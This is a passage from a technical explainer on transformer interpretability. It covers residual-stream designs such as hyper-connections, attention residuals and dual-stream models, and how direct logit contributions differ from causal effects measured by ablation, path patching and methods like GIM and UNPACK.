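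The extra streams increased training time by 6.7% and lowered the 27-billion-parameter model's final loss by 0.021. In an earlier test of unconstrained hyper-connections, the mixing matrices, which depart most from a single stream, alone provided 0.022 of a total improvement of 0.027. DeepSeek-V4 uses the constrained version, and Raschka lists GLM-5.3-Flash as another model with four such streams. *Objective-Specialized Residual Streams in Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (2026) notes that researchers have only begun to study what the separate streams do in trained models, and tries to give each stream a role by training it on a different objective.

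### Attention over earlier layers

Moonshot changed the sum in another way. In an ordinary transformer, every layer output enters the stream with a weight of one, so the stream grows with depth and each new output makes up a smaller part of it. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Residuals*, let each layer choose how much of every earlier output to read. With $v_0$ as the embedding and $v_i$ as the output of layer $i$, the input to layer $\ell$ is

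$$h_\ell = \sum_{i=0}^{\ell-1}\alpha_{i\to\ell}\,v_i, \qquad \alpha_{i\to\ell} = \frac{e^{\,q_\ell\cdot\text{norm}(v_i)}}{\sum_{k=0}^{\ell-1} e^{\,q_\ell\cdot\text{norm}(v_k)}}$$

where $q_\ell$ is a learned vector for each layer. The weights work like attention weights, but they run over layers at a single position instead of over positions.

If we freeze the weights $\alpha_{i\to\ell}$, the input to layer $\ell$ is a linear sum, with no products of mixing matrices to track. The virtual weights from layer $i$ to layer $\ell$ are the usual product multiplied by $\alpha_{i\to\ell}$. However, the layers no longer share one running total, so there is no obvious vector to apply the logit lens to halfway through the model.

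All the $q_\ell$ start at zero, as Raschka explains in *attention residuals*, so at first each layer reads a plain average of the earlier outputs. Because the layer normalises its input, this has the same effect as reading the ordinary sum until training changes the $q_\ell$.

The weights add up to one, so more weight on one earlier output leaves less for the others. A component that changes its layer's output therefore also changes how much later layers read from every other layer, and a sum with frozen weights cannot show this. Replacing an output with zeros does not fully delete it, because its score becomes 0, which still adds $e^0 = 1$ to the denominator and takes weight from the others.

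Storing every layer's output takes a lot of memory, so large models use a version that groups layers into blocks. In *Depth Memory* (2026), layers within a block add their outputs as usual, and each layer attends over the embedding, the sums of the finished blocks and the partial sum of its own block. All the components in a finished block therefore have the same coefficient in any later layer's input. The largest experiments used about eight blocks.

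Raschka reports that attention residuals add about 4% overhead in training and 2% in use, for modest but consistent improvements. Kimi announced in July 2026 that K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, uses them. The released version of the smaller Kimi Linear uses ordinary addition, though it is sometimes listed as another example. Moonshot trained a separate version of it to test attention residuals.

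### A stream designed to be taken apart

Kerce and Fox (2026), in *The Dual-Stream Transformer*, set out to make a model's parts easier to separate. They divide the stream into two vectors, $x = x_t + x_e$. The *token stream* $x_t$ starts as the embedding, and only attention layers write to it. The *context stream* $x_e$ starts at zero, and only MLP layers write to it:

$$x_t \leftarrow x_t + \text{Attn}(x,\,x_t), \qquad x_e \leftarrow x_e + \text{MLP}(x)$$

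Queries, keys and MLP layers read the sum of both streams, but values read only $x_t$. The final state is the same kind of sum as in an ordinary transformer. The restriction on values is useful for path expansion because the heads never copy information that has passed through an MLP layer. Once we freeze the attention patterns and scales, the token stream is therefore a linear function of the token embeddings, as in an attention-only model. MLP layers can still change where the heads attend, and their outputs still contribute to the logits.

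The second restriction gives each head its own block of coordinates, and the model normalises each block separately. In the strictest version, the value and output matrices cannot move information between blocks. Kerce and Fox recommend a version called *Kronecker mixing*, in which these matrices can add a multiple of one block to another but cannot rearrange the coordinates within a block. In a model with six heads, such a matrix needs 36 numbers, compared with 266,256 for an unrestricted matrix at the same width of 516. Apart from the learned gains in the normalisation, the V-composition between two heads becomes a single number, so there is no large matrix for a composition score to summarise.

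These restrictions make the model worse at predicting text:

| Attention matrices | MLP matrices | Validation loss | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | Unrestricted | 2.42 | |
| Kronecker | Unrestricted | 2.48 | 2.5% |
| Separate blocks | Unrestricted | 2.50 | 3.3% |
| Separate blocks | Separate blocks | 2.62 | 7.9% |

All four models already have two streams, so the table doesn't show how much dividing the stream raises the loss. In a separate comparison with Kronecker mixing, the division raised it from 2.58 to 2.67, about 3%. If the two effects add up, the recommended design's loss could be around 6% higher than an ordinary transformer's. These models have fewer than 30 million parameters, and Kerce and Fox trained them on school materials, so the increase could be quite different for a large general model.

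To check that the streams do different things, they removed each one from a trained model. The loss rose by 36% without the token stream and by 9.5% without the context stream. They take the difference as support for the design, but some of it is expected because the token stream also contains the embeddings, which are the model's most direct information about the text.

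## Does a component's contribution tell you its causal effect?

A component's contribution alone doesn't tell you its causal effect, which is the change in the logit when a researcher removes or replaces the component's output and lets the rest of the model respond. Later components may use the output, cancel it or make up for its loss, so a component with a large contribution can have a small effect, and one with zero contribution can have a large effect.

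### Contribution, direct effect and total effect

Let $c$ be what a component writes at the last position, $u$ the unembedding direction of a token, and $\rho$ the frozen normalisation scale. The direct contribution is $u\cdot c/\rho$. To *ablate* the component, a researcher replaces $c$ with another vector $\tilde c$, which can be all zeros, the component's average output, or its output on an unrelated text (*resample ablation*).

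McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, take two measures of the result from the theory of causal inference. The *direct effect* is the change in the logit if every other component keeps its normal output. The *total effect* is the change if all later components recalculate their outputs. Because the final stream is a sum,

$$\text{total effect} = \frac{u\cdot(\tilde c-c)}{\rho} + \sum_{k\text{ later}}\frac{u\cdot(\tilde c_k-c_k)}{\rho} + \text{effect of the new scale}$$

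where $c_k$ and $\tilde c_k$ are the outputs of a later component before and after the ablation. The first term on the right is the direct effect. If $\tilde c$ is zero, it equals the direct contribution with the sign reversed. In resample ablation it also includes $u\cdot\tilde c/\rho$, which is usually small because a component's output on an unrelated text rarely favours the same token.

Suppose the residual stream is two numbers wide, the logit is its first coordinate, and there is no normalisation. An early head writes (0, 2), so its direct contribution to the logit is 0. A later head copies the second coordinate into the first, which makes the logit 2. If we remove the early head, the later head copies a zero and the logit falls to 0, so the total effect of removing the early head is −2, although the direct effect is 0. Similarly, the S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small matter mainly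 because the name movers read their output.

The table compares this case with two others, in which the early component does write 2 to the first coordinate:

| Case | Early component's contribution | Later component's contribution | The same after removing the early one | Logit before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relay | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2, then 0 |
| Erasure | 2 | −2 | 0 | 0, then 0 |
| Backup | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2, then 2 |

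McGrath and colleagues use toy models like the last two to show why a total effect of zero is ambiguous. In one, a later component always cancels the early one. In the other, the early component produces the answer, and a later one produces it only if the early one fails. Ablating the early component shows a total effect of zero in both models, but the later component's contribution on the ordinary run differs between them.

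### Erasure in a four-layer model

Elhage and colleagues suspected in 2021 that some components clear space in the crowded stream by deleting what earlier ones wrote. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a clear case in GELU-4L, a model with four layers and a stream 512 numbers wide. They measured how much of a component's output $b$ remains in a later stream $a$ with the *projection ratio*:

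$$PR(a,b) = \frac{a\cdot b}{\|b\|^2}$$

If a head writes (2, 0) and the stream is later (0.5, 3), the ratio along the head's direction is 0.5/2 = 1/4, so a quarter of the head's output is left.

Janiak and colleagues tracked the output of head 0.2 across 300 texts. The ratio was about 1 after the head wrote its output and stayed there until the attention heads in layer 2, where it dropped to 0.12. Six of the eight heads in that layer wrote in the opposite direction to head 0.2, and together they removed a median of 90.7% of its output.

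Two components can write opposite vectors without one reacting to the other, for instance if both respond to the same word. To rule this out, Janiak and colleagues subtracted head 0.2's output from the layer-2 heads' value inputs and left everything else unchanged. This raised the ratio after layer 2 from 0.12 to 0.91, so most of the erasure depends on V-composition with head 0.2.

Direct attribution gives large scores to both head 0.2 and the heads that erase its output. One test measured their contributions to the logit difference between the model's two most likely tokens over 30 texts, counting only the part of the erasing heads' output that depended on head 0.2. The two contributions had a correlation of −0.70, and on average the erasing heads cancelled about 61% of head 0.2's apparent contribution.

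Janiak and colleagues then built prompts for which the scores would be misleading. After "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the model prefers "bottom" to "top", and head 0.2 seems to contribute to that preference. But when they replaced the head's input with 300 unrelated texts, its contribution hardly changed, so it could not have depended on anything about the cupboard. The same replacement greatly changed the contributions of other high-scoring heads. They recommend adding interventions and comparing prompts with different correct answers, which would expose a contribution that never changes.

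### Layers that undo the previous layer

That was one head in a small model. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared the outputs of whole layers on about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven families of open models, including Llama 3 and Gemma, neighbouring layers tended to write in partly opposite directions, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. If the two output vectors have the same length, a layer cancels about a fifth of what the previous layer wrote. Layers further apart did not oppose each other on average.

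To test for a causal link, Patrawala and colleagues changed how much of one layer's output the next layer received. The more it received, the more it wrote in the opposite direction, and the relationship was nearly linear. The next layer almost completely cancelled small changes along some of the strongest directions in the earlier layer's output and reinforced them along others. The researchers suggest that a layer outputs several possible features and the next layer removes the wrong ones, but they did not test this.

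GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models did not show the pattern. Much of the early evidence for direct attribution comes from GPT-2, so it may be of little use for judging how long a middle layer's output persists in Llama or Gemma.

### Self-repair

McGrath and colleagues studied a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. They measured each layer's direct contribution to the model's top answer. They then replaced the layer's output with its outputs on 15 other prompts and measured the total effect.

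They expected the total effect to be at least as large as the contribution, because removing a layer should also harm later layers that depend on it. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller. To find out why, they recalculated the contributions of all later layers after each ablation. In their examples, a later attention layer contributed much more than before. They named this the *Hydra effect*, after the monster that regrows its heads. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the top answer, also lowered it less.

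The more a layer contributed to a prompt's answer, the more the later layers compensated when it was ablated. This relationship was strongest at layer 23 of 32, where it explained 92% of the variance. When a middle layer was ablated, the later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit. Early layers, by contrast, had large total effects but almost no direct ones.

DeepMind trained this model without dropout, a method that switches off random parts of a network during training. So dropout, which some researchers had suggested as the source of such backups, can't explain them here.

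Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested single heads in several model families on ordinary text. They define

$$\text{self-repair} = \text{total effect} - \text{direct effect}$$

If a head contributes 0.5 to the correct token's logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed some self-repair on average, but the amount varied greatly from token to token. On some tokens, self-repair exceeded the head's contribution, so ablating the head improved the prediction.

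Rushing and Nanda traced part of this to the rescaling that happens when an ablation shortens the final stream. They isolated this mechanism in Pythia-160M, where only the final normalisation can respond to the removal of a last-layer head. On tokens where one such head contributed most, resample ablation reduced the normalisation scale 91% of the time, and zeroing the head's output always reduced it. Across models, rescaling made up for roughly 30% of a head's direct effect. They treat this figure as a rough guide because they had to cap extreme values on individual tokens.

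Another part came from a few neurons that normally counteract the head's output and stop doing so when the head is removed. On over 40% of the tokens where head 30.8 of Llama-7B contributed most, a single neuron among the 11,008 in the last MLP layer made up for 10% of the head's direct effect. The neuron that compensated most was not always the same on each token. In a similar test on Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest on more than 16% of tokens. Picking the strongest neurons after the fact also exaggerates their share, because many others change slightly in both directions.

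### Was the compensation there all along?

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that the later components were already opposing the signal and that ablation only releases them, whereas the word "repair" suggests that a component detects damage and switches on. They had four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters judge statements as true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the verdict.

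Instead of deleting these neurons, Ahmad and colleagues varied their signal in steps. A dose $\lambda$ of 1 is the normal activation, −1 is the activation on a matching statement with the opposite answer, and 0 is halfway between them. Between 1 and −1, the effect of a later component on the verdict was close to a straight line:

$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

Suppose a component has an own value of 0.7 and a slope $\gamma$ of −0.7. On the ordinary run the two terms cancel, so it has no net effect. At a dose of 0 its effect is 0.7, so it looks like a backup that has just switched on. If an ablation corresponds to a dose of 0.5, the effect is only 0.35. Ablating with zeros, averages or outputs from other prompts gives different doses, which could explain some of the noise in earlier measurements.

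Of the 81 later neurons and other directions examined, 68 had a slope clearly different from zero, and 52 of these slopes were negative. Seven of the ten heads that could be tested in the Mary-and-John circuit also followed the rule, all with negative slopes. Rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the compensation checked, much less than in Rushing and Nanda's experiments, perhaps because swapping a neuron's activation between similar prompts need not shorten the stream. The evidence supports a simpler account of self-repair than a damage detector, but most of it comes from one task and from components chosen because they write words about truth.

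### Path patching

An ablation changes a component's output for every later component at once, while *path patching* changes it only along chosen routes. For example, the queries of one later head can receive the component's output from a second prompt while everything else receives the original output. Wang and colleagues used path patching to find the heads that act directly on the logits.

Suppose one later head adds 2 to the logit by copying an early head's output, and another subtracts 1 by partly reversing it. Replacing the early head's output with zero only in the copying head's input lowers the logit by 2, and doing so only in the reversing head's input raises it by 1. Replacing it everywhere lowers the logit by just 1, because the two effects partly cancel.

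Path patching can also test explanations of self-repair. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) examines heads in Pythia-410M that retrieve information from the text. Fully ablating these retrieval heads made backup heads contribute more. Removing their output only from the backup heads' inputs did not, so the backup response must depend on other routes as well. Heads that suppress copied words did respond when the retrieval heads' output was removed only from their own inputs, as expected if they react directly to that output.

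The result depends on the second prompt. If that prompt differs from the original only in the names, the test measures only what the component passes on about names. The method is also slow for a broad search, because each of the 28,512 possible connections between heads in GPT-2 small would need its own run.

### Redundancy inside one attention head

Softmax can hide a cause even when no later component responds. *GIM* (Edin, Csordás and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a head with attention weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 on three positions whose values are 1, 1 and 0. The output is 1. If we ablate either of the first two scores alone, its weight moves to the other position and the output is still 1. If we ablate both, all the weight moves to the third position and the output drops to 0.

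Gradients, which measure the effect of very small changes, miss this too. If $A_j$ is the weight on position $j$ and $g_j$ is how much a unit of that weight adds to the logit, the gradient with respect to the score is

$$\frac{\partial\,\text{logit}}{\partial s_j} = A_j\Big(g_j - \sum_k A_k g_k\Big)$$

In the example, this is 0.5 · (1 − 1) = 0 for the first position, so every component that helped produce the score through a query or key also gets no credit by this route.

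Edin and colleagues correct for this with *gradient interaction modifications* (GIM), which leave the model's predictions alone and change only how gradients flow backwards:

- They recalculate the attention weights with the scores divided by 2, which makes the weights more even.
- They freeze the normalisation scales.
- They halve the gradient wherever the model multiplies two calculated quantities, such as a query and a key, so that both do not receive full credit for the product.

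If the scores are 4, 4 and 0, the usual weights are about 0.495, 0.495 and 0.009, and the formula gives 0.0045 for the first position. Halving the scores changes the weights to 0.468, 0.468 and 0.063, and the formula then gives 0.030, more than six times as much.

Edin and colleagues tested GIM on seven models with 1 to 9 billion parameters and six datasets, by removing the highest-ranked parts together and measuring the damage. GIM ranked input tokens best in most combinations of model and dataset. For ranking internal components in Llama 3.2 1B, it was clearly better in early layers, but an older gradient method was slightly better in later ones. Softening the attention weights sometimes made results worse for one Qwen model. Edin and colleagues acknowledge that the softer weights may help for reasons unrelated to redundancy.

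The argument for crediting redundant parts uses an analogy from the philosopher and computer scientist Judea Pearl. If two members of a firing squad each fire a fatal shot, both are responsible for the prisoner's death, even though the prisoner would still have died if either one had missed. A third soldier who would have fired only if the others had missed is not responsible. By this standard, parts that were active on the ordinary run get credit, and a backup that becomes active only after an ablation does not.

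### The case for tracing contributions further back

Direct attribution gives no credit to a component that acts only through others. Chen and colleagues avoid this with UNPACK, the method that recovered connections between heads without replacing any outputs. It starts with each component's direct contribution to a logit, which they call its credit, and passes the credit back through the model in two steps:

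1. Divide a head's credit among source positions, or an MLP layer's among neurons, according to how much each supplied of the output that earned the credit.
2. Divide each share among the earlier components that produced it. For a neuron, these are the components that supplied its input. For a head, a third of the credit goes to each of the queries, keys and values.

Credit in the key branch goes to components at the source position, in proportion to their terms in the attention score. Credit in the query branch goes to components at the destination position in the same way, and credit in the value branch goes to whatever supplied the value. These steps repeat until all the credit reaches the embeddings.

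Take the head of width 1 whose attention score of 2 we split among an embedding and an earlier head. If it has a credit of 0.9 for that source position, each branch receives 0.3:

| Branch | To the embedding | To the earlier head | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keys | 0.075 | 0.225 | source |
| Queries | 0.225 | 0.075 | destination |
| Values | 0.075 | 0.225 | source |

Dividing by the sum of the terms can inflate the credit when they have opposite signs. If two components supply 5 and −4, their sum is 1, so they would get 5 and −4 times the credit being divided. UNPACK therefore never divides by less than 80% of the sum of the terms' absolute values, here 0.8 · 9 = 7.2. Without a limit, UNPACK ranked input tokens no better than chance in a test on 15 prompts. Neither this limit nor the equal split into thirds follows from the model's equations, so the credit isn't exact in the way a direct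 contribution is.

Chen and colleagues compared contributions with ablations in five Pythia models. For every component, they measured how strongly its output changes the attention scores of later heads and the inputs of later neurons. They then removed the output from the inputs of all later attention layers, or of all later MLP layers, and recorded how much worse the model predicted text. The table gives the average rank correlation between the two measures within a layer:

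| Model | Attention layers | MLP layers |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.73 | 0.86 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.86 | 0.90 |

The correlations are high across a 40-fold range of model sizes, but they come from only five components per layer. These were chosen to cover the range of scores, which makes them easier to rank than a whole layer. The test also measured only the strength of connections on general text, so it doesn't show whether the credit that UNPACK traces back from a particular answer predicts the effect of an ablation on that answer.

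The evidence for the traced credit comes from known circuits. UNPACK recovered the Mary-and-John connections described earlier, which Wang and colleagues had established by path patching. UNPACK also did well on GPT-2 small's circuit for completing the end year of a war, where path patching had identified four groups of connections. With the first layer left out, the highest-ranked connection in each group had a median rank of 4 or better. Some other connections in the groups ranked much lower, so the method was better at finding the right group than at finding every connection in it.

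### Credit that never goes away

Chen and colleagues left out the first layer because, as mentioned earlier, its components receive high credit even when no name repeats. The table gives the average share of an S-inhibition head's credit that went to four earlier heads, with and without a repeated name:

| Earlier head | Known role | One name repeats | Three different names |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | Duplicate token | 4.4% | 0.2% |
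| 5.5 | Induction | 3.0% | 0.3% |
| 0.1 | Duplicate token | 10.8% | 14.7% |
| 0.11 | None | 13.9% | 14.4% |

Credit for heads 3.0 and 5.5 almost disappears when there is no repetition to detect. Credit for the first-layer heads does not fall, so Chen and colleagues compare them to a bias term, a constant that a network adds on every input. Unchanged credit does not show that a head does anything specific to the task, but it does not show that the head is irrelevant either. A constant can still be necessary, and head 0.1 has a known role in the circuit.

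This finding also weakens one of the method's main advantages, which is that UNPACK can trace an answer without a second prompt. Distinguishing task-specific credit from constant credit required a second prompt. Chen and colleagues had no suitable one for the task with years, so they could not make the same check there.

### Choosing between contributions and interventions

Contributions take much less compute to measure than causal effects, because one run gives a score for every component. They also don't require deciding what should replace an output. They are often good enough to find parts that matter. *Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) ranked neurons and single channels of attention heads in a model built like GPT-2 small. Keeping only eight of them at the final position, and setting all the others there to zero, was typically enough to reproduce the prediction. Eight chosen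 at random never reproduced it in 115 attempts. But across 18 models, the contributions against the predicted token added up to a median of seven times the net total, so a component can have a large score and still be part of a cancellation.

Where a contribution comes from can matter more than its size. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) ranks heads by how much they contribute from the passage that contains the answer. Ablating the top heads badly damaged the models' answers, while ablating heads with equally large contributions from other parts of the text did no more damage than ablating random heads.

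Only an intervention can show that the model needs a component, and the result depends on how the intervention is done. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) compares two ways of zeroing a head in a model with 144 heads. The correct way removes the head's result before the output matrix, which mixes the results of all heads into each coordinate. A common shortcut applies the zeroing after the matrix. Its effects had almost no correlation with the correct ones (0.06), and the two methods shared none of their five most important heads. The paper also recommends choosing heads on one set of texts and testing them on another, with random heads from the same layers as a comparison.

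The choice depends on the question:

| Question | Method | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| What produced this logit on this prompt? | Direct contributions | Large terms may cancel, and early components may act indirectly |
| Does the model need this component? | Ablation | Later components or rescaling may hide the loss |
| Which later component uses its output? | Path patching | The result depends on the replacement prompt |
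| Can several components replace each other? | Ablating them together | The model may lose unrelated abilities too |
| Which of thousands of connections are worth testing? | UNPACK or GIM | Some high scores may have nothing to do with the task |

Many studies now combine these methods. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026), for example, ranks heads by their contributions and then ablates or replaces the selected heads' outputs. It doesn't assume that the contributions add up to the effect. If a head has a large contribution but ablating it has little effect, researchers can recalculate the contributions of all later components after the ablation to see which ones changed. If a head has a small contribution but a large effect, path patching can find the components that read its output.
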